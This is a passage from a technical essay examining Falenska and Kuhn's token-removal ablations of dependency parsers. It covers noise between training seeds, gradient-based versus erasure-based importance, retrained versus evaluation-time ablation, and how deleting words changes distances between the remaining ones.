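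Falenska and Kuhn conclude that information about partial subtrees "strongly influences" the parsers' decisions, and that the parsers cannot easily compensate for losing it. The results for s0L, s1R and siblings give this some support, because a parser that could get the same information just as well from the remaining words would not have lost accuracy, unless the removal harmed it in some other way.

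### Are the drops larger than the variation between training runs?

Two parsers with the same design and training data differ a little in accuracy if they start from different random seeds, so a small drop might have nothing to do with the missing token. Falenska and Kuhn compared their intact parsers' six test scores per treebank with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the scores. They report no such test for the removals, even though they write that dropping grandparents "significantly harms" the parser.

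Using the same test on the removals would have meant training 60 parsers for each position, six for each of ten treebanks. But the published standard deviations of the intact parsers give a rough idea of how large a drop would have to be:

| Parser | Smallest standard deviation | Largest standard deviation | Mean over ten treebanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-based, simple | 0.16 (Finnish) | 0.74 (Korean) | 0.34 |
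| Graph-based, simple | 0.15 (Penn Treebank) | 0.41 (Chinese) | 0.26 |

Random differences partly cancel out when we average over ten treebanks. If s_k is the standard deviation on treebank k, the standard deviation of the average of ten single runs is

√(s_1² + … + s_10²) / 10

The standard error of an average score is about 0.12 LAS for the transition-based parser and 0.09 for the graph-based one. A drop is the difference between an intact average and an ablated one, so we multiply by √2 to get its standard error, which is about 0.17 and 0.12. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors, variation between seeds alone would be unlikely to produce an average drop of more than about 0.35 points in the transition-based parser or 0.25 in the graph-based parser.

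This estimate assumes that the ablated parsers vary about as much as the intact ones, that development scores vary about as much as test scores, and that all treebanks have equal weight, although larger treebanks may count for more in the joined development sets. Even so, 0.35 points is less than 2% of the height of a 20-point axis. The drops that are easy to see on Falenska and Kuhn's chart, which should include those for s0L, s1R and siblings, are probably several times larger than the noise.

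Small differences between bars are less reliable. If two positions cause drops within a few tenths of a point of each other, another set of seeds could reverse their order. Results for a single language are also less reliable, because the noise isn't averaged across languages. On Korean, the difference between two single runs of the transition-based parser has a standard deviation of about 1.05 points, so even a two-point drop would be borderline.

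### Frequency and effect per case

Because a removal can only do harm when there is a token to remove, the total drop mixes frequency with the effect per case. If we ignore the effects of one mistake on later decisions, the relation is simply

total drop = share of decisions with a removal × average loss at those decisions

Very different positions can have the same total:

| Decisions with a removal | Loss at those decisions | Total drop |
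|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 2% | 20 points | 0.4 points |

These invented numbers illustrate differences that can't be seen in a bar chart of total drops. In the top row, the parser depends heavily on a word that is usually absent. In the middle row, it gets a little help from a word that is present half the time. The bottom row has the same loss per decision as the top row, but its total is close to the level of random variation.

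Falenska and Kuhn note that the drops depend on both impact and frequency. They average each position's impact over the cases in which it contains a token, and plot its frequency next to its impact. The positions for inner children are often empty, so a noticeable total drop means that the loss must be fairly large when they do contain a token. Siblings may lead children and grandparents partly because they are common, so the largest bar for the graph-based parser doesn't show that an individual sibling matters more than an individual grandparent.

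Dividing each drop by the frequency of the position would give a rough loss per case, but this would combine a word's importance to the immediate decision with the effect of a mistake there on later decisions. If removing a token leads the parser to take s0 off the stack too early, several arcs may be wrong, whereas a wrong label affects only one.

A more direct test would put the parser in configurations taken from the correct tree, look only at decisions where the position contains a token, and count how often the intact and ablated parsers choose the correct next action. This would exclude the effect of later mistakes. Falenska and Kuhn don't report such a comparison. The total drop they report measures how much of the parser's overall accuracy depends on having the words in a given position, which is a different but also reasonable thing to measure.

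### Why gradients and removal can disagree

The gradients and the removals identify the same positions as important in Falenska and Kuhn's parsers, which makes both results more convincing. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, with every other word in place, whereas deleting the word is a large change that also shortens the sentence.

According to *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), erasing an input directly measures the change in the output, while a gradient approximates that change with less computation. The approximation can be poor because networks contain functions that level off. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls this saturation, where gradients come close to zero in a well-fitted model. An input can then have a small gradient even though the output would be very different without it.

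A small example shows how far apart the measures can be. Take a score with two inputs, tanh(a) + 10b, where a = 3 and b = 0.01. The function tanh, which LSTMs also use, is steep near zero and almost flat at 3. *The elephant in the interpretability room* discusses two alternatives to the plain gradient. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input itself, while integrated gradients first averages the gradient over the path from a neutral baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero, the results are:

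| Measure | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total gradient, as in impact | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Fall in the score when the input is set to zero | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Setting a to zero lowers the score ten times as much as setting b to zero, yet b has nearly all the impact. Multiplying the gradient by the input reduces the error but still ranks b first. Integrated gradients gives the right answer here because its path includes the steep part of tanh. Impact measures what *The elephant in the interpretability room* calls sensitivity, which is what a plain gradient measures, rather than saliency, which is the effect that a particular input actually has on the prediction.

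Falenska and Kuhn could not have found many disagreements of this kind, because they chose the positions to remove for their high impact. They would probably have missed a position where the gradient was close to zero but removal did serious damage. To find out how well impact predicts the drops, they would also have had to remove tokens from a range of low-impact positions.

Impact also measures the change in only one score at a time, whereas a parser chooses an action by comparing scores. Suppose RIGHT-ARC has a score of 5 and SHIFT a score of 3. If changing a word lowers both by 1, the word has an impact on the winning score, but the parser still chooses RIGHT-ARC. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* addresses the same problem in language models, which choose among possible next words. Its contrastive version of erasure subtracts the fall in a chosen alternative's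 score from the fall in the correct word's score. In the parser example, this gives 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly indicates that the word made no difference to the choice between the two actions.

LAS avoids this problem because it counts only the arcs and labels in the parser's final output, but it is coarser. If removing a word narrows the lead of RIGHT-ARC from 2 points to 0.1, neither the tree nor LAS changes. A parser could therefore rely somewhat on a word in thousands of decisions, even if removing it reduces accuracy in only a few of them.

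The two measures also differ in which parsers they use. Falenska and Kuhn computed impact from gradients in the intact parser, which produced the original scores. Each drop compares that parser with another one, trained from the start to parse without the token.

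## Does a drop show what the parser uses, or what a retrained parser cannot recover?

A parser trained without a certain word can learn to use other words instead. The original parser may therefore have relied on that word more than Falenska and Kuhn's drops suggest.

### Removing a word before or after training

If we add *that* to the earlier example, we get *I know that she left*. Two words then indicate the correct label for the clause: *that*, which is now s0L and introduces a full clause, and *she*, the subject.

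Suppose an intact parser relies mostly on *that*. In an evaluation-time ablation, we delete *that* from the trained parser's input. The parser may then choose the wrong label, even though *she* is still there and *I know she left* is ordinary English. In a retrained ablation, we train a new parser that never receives s0L when it makes such decisions. Training would push this parser to use *she* instead, and its accuracy might not fall at all. These results would show that the first parser used *that*, but that a parser of the same design can do without it.

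*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a work on detecting gamma rays, draws the same distinction between testing a trained model, which shows which features the model relies on, and retraining it, which shows how much performance would suffer if a feature were unavailable. An engineer deciding whether to build a parser without some source of information needs the retraining result, while tests on the trained model are what someone needs to explain an existing parser's decisions.

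### Why ideal retraining can only reduce the drop

The two drops are related. Let E(w, full) be the average error of a parser with weights w on intact input, and let E(w, removed) be its average error when the chosen token is removed.

1. Ordinary training finds the weights w_full that make E(w, full) as small as possible.
2. The evaluation-time ablation keeps these weights, so the error rises by E(w_full, removed) − E(w_full, full).
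3. Training with the token missing finds the weights w_removed that make E(w, removed) as small as possible.
4. The new parser has the same architecture as the old one, so it could have ended up with the old weights. Its error is therefore no higher than theirs: E(w_removed, removed) ≤ E(w_full, removed).
5. Subtracting E(w_full, full) from both sides shows that the error rises by no more with retraining than without it.

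The difference between the two drops is the amount that retraining recovers. Part of it may come from learning to use substitutes, as with *she* in the example, and part from getting used to strange input. A parser trained on complete sentences might make mistakes on *The letter from arrived late* that have little to do with *Paris*, because the input is unlike the sentences it was trained on. We can't determine from the two drops alone how much of the recovery comes from each.

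The argument assumes ideal conditions, and step 4 requires that the old weights fit the new parser. They may not have fit in Falenska and Kuhn's tests of s0, s1 and b0, because the scorer may have received a shorter, context-free vector for the removed token.

Steps 1 and 3 assume that training finds the best weights for the language as a whole. In practice, it finds fairly good weights for a limited set of sentences. A parser retrained on a small treebank may learn accidental patterns and do worse on new sentences than the old weights would. It may also get an unlucky random seed. If deleting a rare word lowers a finished parser's score by 0.1 points, the variation between training runs could easily make a retrained parser appear to lose half a point, or to improve. An evaluation-time ablation avoids this noise because it uses the same weights with and without the word.

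Even unlimited data would not guarantee that the inequality holds for LAS, because the transition-based parser learns to choose single actions, while LAS scores complete trees. Weights that improve the choice of actions will usually improve LAS too, but they may not.

### Deleting words from a finished language model

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, carried out evaluation-time ablations on LSTM language models, which predict each word of a text from the words before it. They measured the effect on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts:

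perplexity = exp(average of −log P(word | preceding words))

A perplexity of 60 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Khandelwal and colleagues used two text collections, the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and averaged results over three trained models for each.

In one experiment on the Penn Treebank, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the model 300 words of context and deleted all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) except those among the five most recent words. Perplexity rose by about 65%, compared with only 17% when they deleted the same number of words at random. Deleting all the function words, such as articles and prepositions, raised it by about 15%, not very different from deleting equally many random words. When they spared the 20 most recent words, only deleting content words still had a sizeable effect.

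The random-deletion control matters because deleting any tokens shortens the context and makes it ungrammatical. If these effects explained all the damage, random deletions should have been as harmful as deleting content words. The comparison is still imperfect, since text without nouns or verbs is probably more unusual as input to the model than text with random gaps.

Another experiment measured perplexity on words that had already appeared in the text, which the model might simply copy. When the earlier occurrence was among the 50 most recent words, deleting the word from the context raised perplexity by almost 9%. Replacing it with other words raised perplexity by up to 14%, so part of the harm from a replacement evidently comes from the new word rather than from losing the old one. When the only earlier occurrences were further away, deleting them raised perplexity by just 2%, and replacing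 them also made little difference. Deleting everything beyond the last 50 words raised it by 12% in these cases, so the model was apparently using the general content of the distant text rather than copying the word.

Khandelwal and colleagues did not retrain, because they wanted to know what a normally trained model uses. They describe the losses they measured as "upper bounds" that would probably be lower if the model had also learned to handle such changes to its input, as the inequality predicts.

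They also make a rough comparison with a model trained on short contexts. Cutting the context of their finished model to 13 words raised its perplexity by 25%. In 2017, Ciprian Chelba and colleagues trained an LSTM with only 13 words of context, and its perplexity was about 8% higher than that of an LSTM with unlimited context. This suggests that training could recover about two thirds of the apparent loss, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

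### Measuring the information a model can use

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, chose retraining for the opposite reason, to separate the loss of information from the effect of inputs unlike those seen in training. Their models were transformers, in which each position can draw directly on all earlier positions instead of receiving a running summary of them.

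Their measure builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020). In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. This is of no help to a reader who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class V of models that a predictor is allowed to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is

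I_V(X → Y) = min over p in V of E[−log p(Y)] − min over p in V of E[−log p(Y | X)]

E is the average over the data, and "min" is the lowest error that models in V can reach or approach. The first term is the error of the best model that predicts Y without X, and the second is the error of the best model that receives X. In a language model, Y is the next word and X is the context, so measuring usable information means training one model without the context and another with it, then comparing their errors.

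Xu and colleagues require every class V to include models that ignore X. Extra input therefore can't make the best model worse, so usable information is never negative. This definition assumes unlimited data, but Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. The limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more flexible classes of models, which can overfit.

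O'Connor and Andreas use this to measure how much information a change to the context destroys. Let f be a change, such as deleting everything except nouns, that applies to all but the last k words. The ablated information is

A(f, k) = [I_V(full context → Y) − I_V(changed context → Y)] / [I_V(full context → Y) − I_V(last k words → Y)]

The denominator is the usable information that the distant words add to the last k words. The numerator is how much of that information disappears when f changes the distant words. In an invented example, the average error is 3.10 with only the recent words, 3.00 with the full context, and 3.02 with the distant context reduced to nouns. The ablated information is then 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%.

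O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model for each change to the context, using about 103 million words from Wikipedia. Each model received 512 tokens of changed context followed by up to 512 intact tokens. For predictions in the first 256 intact tokens (their mid-range condition), deleting everything but the nouns from the changed context removed 20% of the usable information, and deleting everything but the nouns and verbs removed 13%. Shuffling all the words removed 41%, but shuffling only within groups of three removed 14%.

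For predictions further from the changed text, a model trained with only the content words kept did better than one trained on the full context. With unlimited data this would be impossible, since the model with the full context could learn to ignore the function words. O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the deletions reduced overfitting. Their model's perplexity was roughly 11% higher on new text than on its training text, which is consistent with this explanation. A parser retrained without certain words could likewise lose little accuracy, or even gain some, despite a real loss of information, if deleting the words reduces overfitting.

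They then repeated several of the tests, changing the contexts only at evaluation time. They trained a model on ordinary text, sometimes replacing the distant half of the context with padding (an empty filler symbol) so that the model would be familiar with it. Deleting words by part of speech now had a large effect, even where the retrained models had lost no usable information. Some kinds of shuffling, however, did little harm in either test. The choice of test can therefore change which kinds of information seem important, as well as how important they seem.

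The 20% figure doesn't apply to parsing. O'Connor and Andreas left the most recent words intact and point out that their tests don't cover grammar within a sentence, which is what a parser depends on. But Falenska and Kuhn's procedure follows the same logic. It compares the best parsers they could train with and without a word, using LAS instead of average error. *RouteAlign* (2026), which describes a system that assigns tasks to suitable language models, uses a similar test on a much simpler model. It explains that refitting a model after removing a feature allows the remaining features to compensate, so the change in performance measures what the feature contributes given everything else. Likewise, the parser's drop for s0L measures what that word adds when all the other words are available.

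### Can we trust a model's mistakes on unfamiliar input?

The best-known argument for retraining comes from image recognition. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) evaluates methods that rank an image's pixels by their importance to a model. One obvious test is to remove the top-ranked pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues objected that the model might fail simply because it had never been trained on images with missing pixels.

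Hooker et al. (2019) showed how much accuracy a network can lose because damaged inputs are unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such damaged images reached 63.53%, so most of the information the task required was still there. Their remove-and-retrain benchmark therefore removes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and the test images and trains five new networks for each condition.

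Hooker and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the correct answer. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. A trained linear model soon lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until the researchers began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining gives a misleading result.

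But the way they generated the data suggests another interpretation. All 16 features contained the same random noise, in different proportions. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to measure this noise and subtract it from the other four. If we remove those 12, the subtraction no longer works and accuracy falls. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features. So the original model did use features that a new model could do without, as with *that* and *she*.

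Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply more generally to Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause of a drop is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the change to the input caused the change in its prediction. A different model, one trained on such inputs, might have responded differently, but the drop describes only the model that was tested.

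Hase and colleagues nevertheless think off-distribution inputs are a problem, because a model's response to them may depend on things it never learned from data. Suppose we train a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then test a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model has never been trained on this symbol, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and other settings. Yet most people who are told a word is "important" to a model assume this reflects something the model has learned. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, meaning that they communicate something other than what people expect.

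Their solution is to train the model on damaged inputs from the beginning. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and it raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, the method of removal also mattered a good deal. In one comparison, accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower when words were deleted outright, as Falenska and Kuhn do, than when they were hidden inside the network. After the training, the differences between methods almost disappeared.

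An experimenter could do the same with a parser by training it on both complete sentences and sentences with a random word missing, then removing each position in turn without retraining. Every test would use the same weights, and short or incomplete sentences would resemble the training data. But a parser trained this way may learn to depend less on any single word, so the results might not apply to parsers trained in the usual way.

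How unusual the input looks after a deletion also depends on the word removed. Removing *small* from *a small cat* leaves an ordinary phrase, while removing *Paris* from *from Paris* leaves a preposition without its noun. Falenska and Kuhn train even their intact parsers with word dropout, which gives them some practice with unknown words but none with missing ones. Removing tokens from these parsers only at evaluation could therefore overstate the importance of nouns compared with adjectives.

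### Recent evidence on how far the two tests differ

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared the two kinds of ablation in networks that label every position of a long sequence, such as a genome. Each block in these networks combines information from a limited range of positions. Tian deleted the long-range blocks from a trained network and also trained a new network without them.

In some networks, each long-range block also contained a normalization layer, which rescales numbers using their average over the whole sequence. This average gives every position a summary of the sequence, even without the long-range blocks. Deleting a block also deletes its normalization layer, and the remaining weights, trained to depend on that layer, could no longer recover the summary. A network retrained without the blocks could get the summary from its remaining layers. Deletion therefore made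 the blocks seem more important than retraining did, by a factor of 8.3 on simulated genomes and 16.1 on real human genetic data.

When the normalization layers used only one position at a time, they provided no such summary. The two tests then differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, using one level of difficulty from Tian's simulations:

| Study | What was missing | Loss at evaluation time | Loss with retraining |
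|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues, compared with Chelba and colleagues | Context beyond 13 words | 25% higher perplexity | 8% higher perplexity |
| Hooker and colleagues | 90% of pixels | 76.2 points | 13.2 points |
| Tian, normalization over the sequence | Long-range blocks | 41.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Tian, normalization at each position | Long-range blocks | 43.7 points | 37.4 points |

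The drop without retraining is larger in every row, as the inequality predicts, but by a factor that ranges from about 1.2 to 9. No standard correction converts one kind of drop into the other. Tian recommends retraining when deleting a component also damages a path that carries other information, and considers deletion from the trained network appropriate when it removes nothing else. Each LSTM summary builds on the previous one, so deleting *Paris* in a trained parser could also distort what the state of *arrived* contains about *letter*. Tian's warning is therefore relevant here, although it concerns parts of a network rather than words.

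Retraining has its own problems if the aim is to understand an existing model. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a retrained model can exploit information the original model never used. An explanation may then correctly identify the features the original used, yet seem poor because the retrained model does well without them.

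Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the supposedly important features instead of removing them, and adjusting the existing model instead of training a new one. In the most restricted version, they adjust only its final layer. With this approach, integrated gradients consistently ranked above two simpler gradient methods on small image datasets, while all three did worse than random choice under remove-and-retrain. They take this ranking as a sign that their test works, because theory favours integrated gradients. That reasoning is somewhat circular, and with one larger network, integrated gradients did hardly better than chance even in their test.

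An experimenter could also keep the encoder's weights fixed, remove a token, and retrain only the scorer, which is the parser's final layer. The scorer could adapt to unfamiliar encoder states, but the encoder couldn't learn to collect substitute information from other words. With ideal training, the drop would lie between the drop from evaluation-time ablation, which changes no weights, and the drop from full retraining, which can change all of them. Comparing the three drops would give some idea of how much of the recovery depends on changing the encoder.

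Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a large drop after retraining may reveal little about the original model. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with scattered pixels missing but only 28.2% with a rectangle missing, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill the gap. Neither removal was based on a trained network. Blurring the importance maps of existing methods also improved their remove-and-retrain scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the model. The drop after retraining therefore depends heavily on how hard the missing part is to reconstruct. The large drop for siblings in the graph-based parser may partly reflect how hard it is for any parser to guess a sibling from the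 rest of the sentence.

### What Falenska and Kuhn's drops support

Falenska and Kuhn claim that structural context strongly influences the parsers' decisions and that the parsers can't easily compensate for losing it. The drops support the second claim more directly. The retrained parsers had the chance to learn substitutes and were still noticeably less accurate. An ablation at evaluation time could not have shown this, because it gives the parser no chance to adapt.

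The word "easily" matters because the new parsers had the same architecture and the same limited treebanks. A larger encoder, more data or vectors from a pretrained model might have made up for more of the loss. Retraining also can't restore information that a deletion removes by accident. When Gaddy and colleagues trained parsers on small windows of text, cutting off the distant words also removed information about the size and position of a phrase, so they let each LSTM learn different starting values for different positions. Falenska and Kuhn made no comparable correction for the distances that their deletions change.

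The drop supports the first claim indirectly. If the intact parser made the same decisions with or without s0L, a well-trained new parser could match its accuracy without that word by learning the same weights. The new parsers did clearly worse, so the intact one probably benefited from the word's presence in some way. The gradients support this more directly, because Falenska and Kuhn computed them in the intact parsers.

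How strongly the intact parsers relied on each word is less certain. With good training, a retrained drop is roughly a minimum for the evaluation-time drop, which could be several times larger. The order of the positions could also be different, because some words are easier to replace than others. In particular, the tiny drop for s2R shows that a new parser can manage without that word. The intact parser may still have used it. These are the possible combinations if we had both drops for a position:

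| Evaluation-time drop | Retrained drop | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The parser uses the word, and a new parser can't fully replace it |
| Large | Small | The parser uses a replaceable word, or the shortened sentence confuses it |
| Small | Small | The parser hardly depends on the word |
| Small | Large | The new parser trained badly, or the difference is noise |

Falenska and Kuhn report only the retrained drops, so s2R could belong in either the second or the third row.

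## How much of a drop comes from changed distances between words?

In *The letter from Paris arrived late*, deleting *Paris* also brings *letter* and *arrived* one position closer together. If the parser uses distance to link words, the deletion could cause a mistake even if *Paris* itself contributed nothing. Falenska and Kuhn give changed distances as an example of why their drops only approximate a token's influence, but they don't measure how much of any drop the change explains.

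### Which distances change

A deletion changes the distance between two words only if the deleted token stood between them. In the transition-based parser, every word between s1 and s0 is one that the parser has already attached, directly or through other words, to one of the two (unless it has used SWAP). Therefore

distance(s1, s0) = 1 + descendants of s1 on its right + descendants of s0 on its left

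For *letter* and *arrived*, this gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

The tokens at s1R and s0L, and the inner children that Falenska and Kuhn tested, always lie between s1 and s0, so removing any of them brings s1 and s0 one position closer together. But s2R lies between s2 and s1, so removing it changes none of the distances among s1, s0 and b0. Falenska and Kuhn found large drops for s1R and s0L, noticeable drops for the inner children, and almost no drop for s2R. Shortened distances could have produced much the same pattern.

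Other results suggest that the words themselves matter too. Falenska and Kuhn also measured impact using gradients, which leaves every word in place, and s1R and s0L still had the highest impact after s0, s1 and b0. In the parser without a BiLSTM, adding a vector for s0L raised LAS by about five points without moving any word.

Removing grandparents in the graph-based parser provides another check. In a tree without crossing arcs, every word between a head and its dependent descends from that head, so the head's own head, the grandparent, can't be between them. Removing it therefore doesn't change the distance between a correct head and its dependent, yet accuracy fell. Distances may still have changed for wrong candidate pairs. For example, *arrived* is the head of *letter* and stands between *letter* and *late*, so removing it brings those two words closer together.

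Retraining can't restore the original distances, because the scorer receives no signal that a token is missing. When the token at s1R is removed, *People there waited* gives the encoder the same input as *People waited*, so the parser can't learn to add one to the distance only in the first sentence.

The formula also shows that distance roughly summarizes the partial tree. If s1 and s0 are next to each other, s1 has no right children and s0 has no left children. A parser that can no longer recover this distance loses some structural context, even if it never used the identity of the children.

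### How an LSTM can keep track of distance

The parser's input vectors contain no position numbers, but an LSTM can count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how it can do so in its cell state, the internal memory that it carries from one word to the next. For a single number c in the cell state, each step computes

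c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

The gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g_t lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and g_t is the same for every word, c grows by a fixed amount per word, so it can count words. Setting i_t to 0 and f_t to 1 pauses the count, and setting both to 0 resets it.

Weiss and colleagues checked whether ordinary training produces such counters. They trained small LSTMs to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, and found that certain numbers in the cell state rose with each a and fell with each b. An LSTM trained on strings with n up to 100 was still accurate up to n = 256. Beyond that, small errors built up, as they would if a count rose by 0.99 and fell by 0.98. A GRU, a similar network that can't count in this way, began to accept strings with one b too many once n passed 38.

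Suppose the forward LSTM in a parser counts words by adding 0.1 for each one. The count is 0.2 at *letter* and 0.5 at *arrived*, or 0.4 at *arrived* if *Paris* is missing. The LSTM applies tanh to the count before outputting it, which gives 0.20, 0.46 and 0.38. The scorer could easily detect the change at *arrived*.

An encoder that counts positions would have more trouble measuring distance late in a long sentence, because tanh levels off. At positions 37 and 40, the outputs would be 0.9988 and 0.9993, even though the words are three positions apart. Weiss and colleagues note that comparing two counters through tanh is unreliable for this reason. An encoder could avoid this by restarting its counts, for example at each verb.

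*Viable Dependency Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) provides direct evidence that encoders trained for parsing can supply distances. Its BiLSTM was trained to predict each word's head from that word's encoder state alone, using several ways of describing where the head is. The same head could be "position 5", "three words to the right" or "the first verb to the right". On English development data, LAS was 42.65 with absolute positions, 88.67 with distances in words, and 91.76 with descriptions of the third kind.

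Deleting *Paris* makes "three words to the right" wrong but leaves "the first verb to the right" correct, so the harm from a deletion depends on what kind of distance the encoder tracks. Strzyz and colleagues trained their network to predict these descriptions, so their results show what a BiLSTM can learn, not what Falenska and Kuhn's encoders learned.

### A distance feature that added nothing

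Distance is useful to a parser because most arcs are short, and because some words typically attach further away than others. Qi, Dozat and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Dependency Parsing from Scratch*, built this into a graph-based parser with a BiLSTM. For each pair of words, their parser predicts how far apart the two would be if they were linked, and lowers the arc's score according to the difference δ between the predicted and the actual distance:

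P(distance | arc) ∝ 1 / (1 + δ²/2)

If the parser predicts a distance of three and the actual distance is two, the distance term falls to two thirds of its maximum. Leaving this term out lowered average LAS from 87.60 to 87.43, a small but statistically significant loss. Leaving out a similar term for whether the head comes before or after its dependent lowered LAS by only 0.05 points. Deleting tokens doesn't change the order of the remaining words, so it doesn't affect that information.

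Falenska and Kuhn gave their graph-based parser a learned vector for the distance between head and dependent, but found it redundant when the parser had a BiLSTM. They suggest that the BiLSTM may already encode this distance, or may be unable to use it in a meaningful way.

If the encoder states contain distances that the scorer uses, deleting a word corrupts those distances, so part of the drop has nothing to do with which word was removed. If the parser can't use distance, the drop must come from the missing word or from the unusual sequence the deletion creates.

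The findings of Strzyz and colleagues and Qi and colleagues strongly suggest that a BiLSTM parser can use distance at least a little. The small gain from Qi and colleagues' term suggests that encoder states contain most, but not all, of the useful information about distance. Their term also had its own training objective, which may be why it helped when Falenska and Kuhn's simpler feature didn't. The distance confound is therefore probably real, but none of these results shows how large it is.

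Falenska and Kuhn mention distance again when they discuss removing s0, s1 and b0. Suppose they remove *letter*, which is s1, and recompute the state of *arrived* from *The from Paris arrived late*. The state of *arrived* then can't contain the distance to *letter*, because *letter* isn't in the input. If the scorer receives only the context-free input vector for *letter*, that vector doesn't contain a position either. If it receives the state of *letter* from the full sentence, it may still get the position of *letter*, but the count at *arrived* will be too low by one. On either reading of their procedure, the drops for these three tokens are especially likely to include some loss of distance.

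### How Gaddy and colleagues restored positions

Gaddy and colleagues had a similar problem when they restricted their constituency parser's LSTMs to k words around each end of a phrase. Their parser represents a phrase by the difference between the LSTM outputs at its two ends. If these outputs contain a count of words, their difference indicates the phrase's length. The restricted LSTM starts afresh near each end, so the parser loses this length information along with the distant words.

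Each LSTM learned different starting states for different positions, which were meant to make up for starting partway through a sentence. An LSTM that starts at the twelfth word could begin with a count of twelve instead of zero. So most of the 2.3 points of F1 that the parser lost with a three-word window probably came from the missing words rather than from changed distances.

Their shuffling experiment supports this. They shuffled the distant words on the left and right separately, which preserved the number of words on each side. Accuracy fell less than when they cut those words off, so the words were evidently useful even in the wrong order.

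Gaddy and colleagues don't report results without the learned starting states, so we can't tell how much accuracy these states recovered. The method also doesn't transfer directly to Falenska and Kuhn's test, because it adjusts the state from which a restricted LSTM starts reading, and a token deleted from the middle of a sentence leaves a gap after the LSTM has already started.

### Keeping the gap with a placeholder

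The obvious remedy is to replace the token instead of deleting it. If p is a placeholder vector, the state of token i becomes

v_i^(j→p) = BiLSTM(x_1, …, x_(j−1), p, x_(j+1), …, x_n, i)

*Letter* and *arrived* are then still three positions apart, and something still follows *from*. But no vector simply means "nothing". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that deleting part of an input can make it ill-formed, but that fixed replacements such as zeros or a padding symbol can also be unlike the training data. These are the main options for *Paris*:

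| Placeholder | What it preserves besides the gap | Has an ordinary parser met it in training? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Nothing specific to *Paris* | No | Its effect on the LSTM is arbitrary |
| Average of all input vectors | What tokens have in common | No | It may not resemble any real token |
| Unknown-word vector with the original tag | That the token is a proper noun | Yes, but not often | The tag may be what the parser needs |
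| Another word with the same tag, such as *Monday* | The tag | Yes | It adds false information |
| Learned vector | What is typical of tokens in this position | No, unless the parser trains with it | It needs extra training |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect a network to treat zero as neutral. An LSTM still performs a step when its input is zero, and its cell state may change because its gates also depend on its previous output and on fixed terms learned in training.

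Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argue that zeros produce sentences outside the training distribution, which makes the explanations misleading. They propose averaging the model's predictions over the words that could have filled the position. This avoids relying on one arbitrary substitute, but when Hase and colleagues compared methods on pretrained text classifiers, its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below the best method's. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than a mask symbol, which was used in the original training of one of the classifiers, BERT. These tests removed between 20% and 80% of the words, so the differences for a single token would probably be smaller.

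Placeholders also reveal where the missing token was, which deletion mostly avoids. A retrained parser can learto use this information. For example, a placeholder at s1R marks the rightmost child of s1. The scorer normally has no record of the arcs already built, so the placeholder gives it new information about the tree and could even raise accuracy. In the graph-based parser, the correct tree determines which token to remove, so the placeholder could reveal part of the answer.

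*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that if a model is trained with missing inputs and a signal showing which ones are missing, ideal training teaches it to average over the values they could have had, given the rest of the input. This holds only if the choice of missing inputs doesn't depend on their values, but it does depend on them if the tree determines the choice. An experimenter could instead train one parser with placeholders at random positions, then test s1R, s0L and the others without further training. The parser would have seen the placeholder in training but would have had no chance to learn that it marks a particular child.

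### Unknown words and the tags that remain

Falenska and Kuhn's parsers already contain one possible placeholder, the unknown-word vector. During training, word dropout replaces a word w with this vector with probability

p(w) = α / (count(w) + α)

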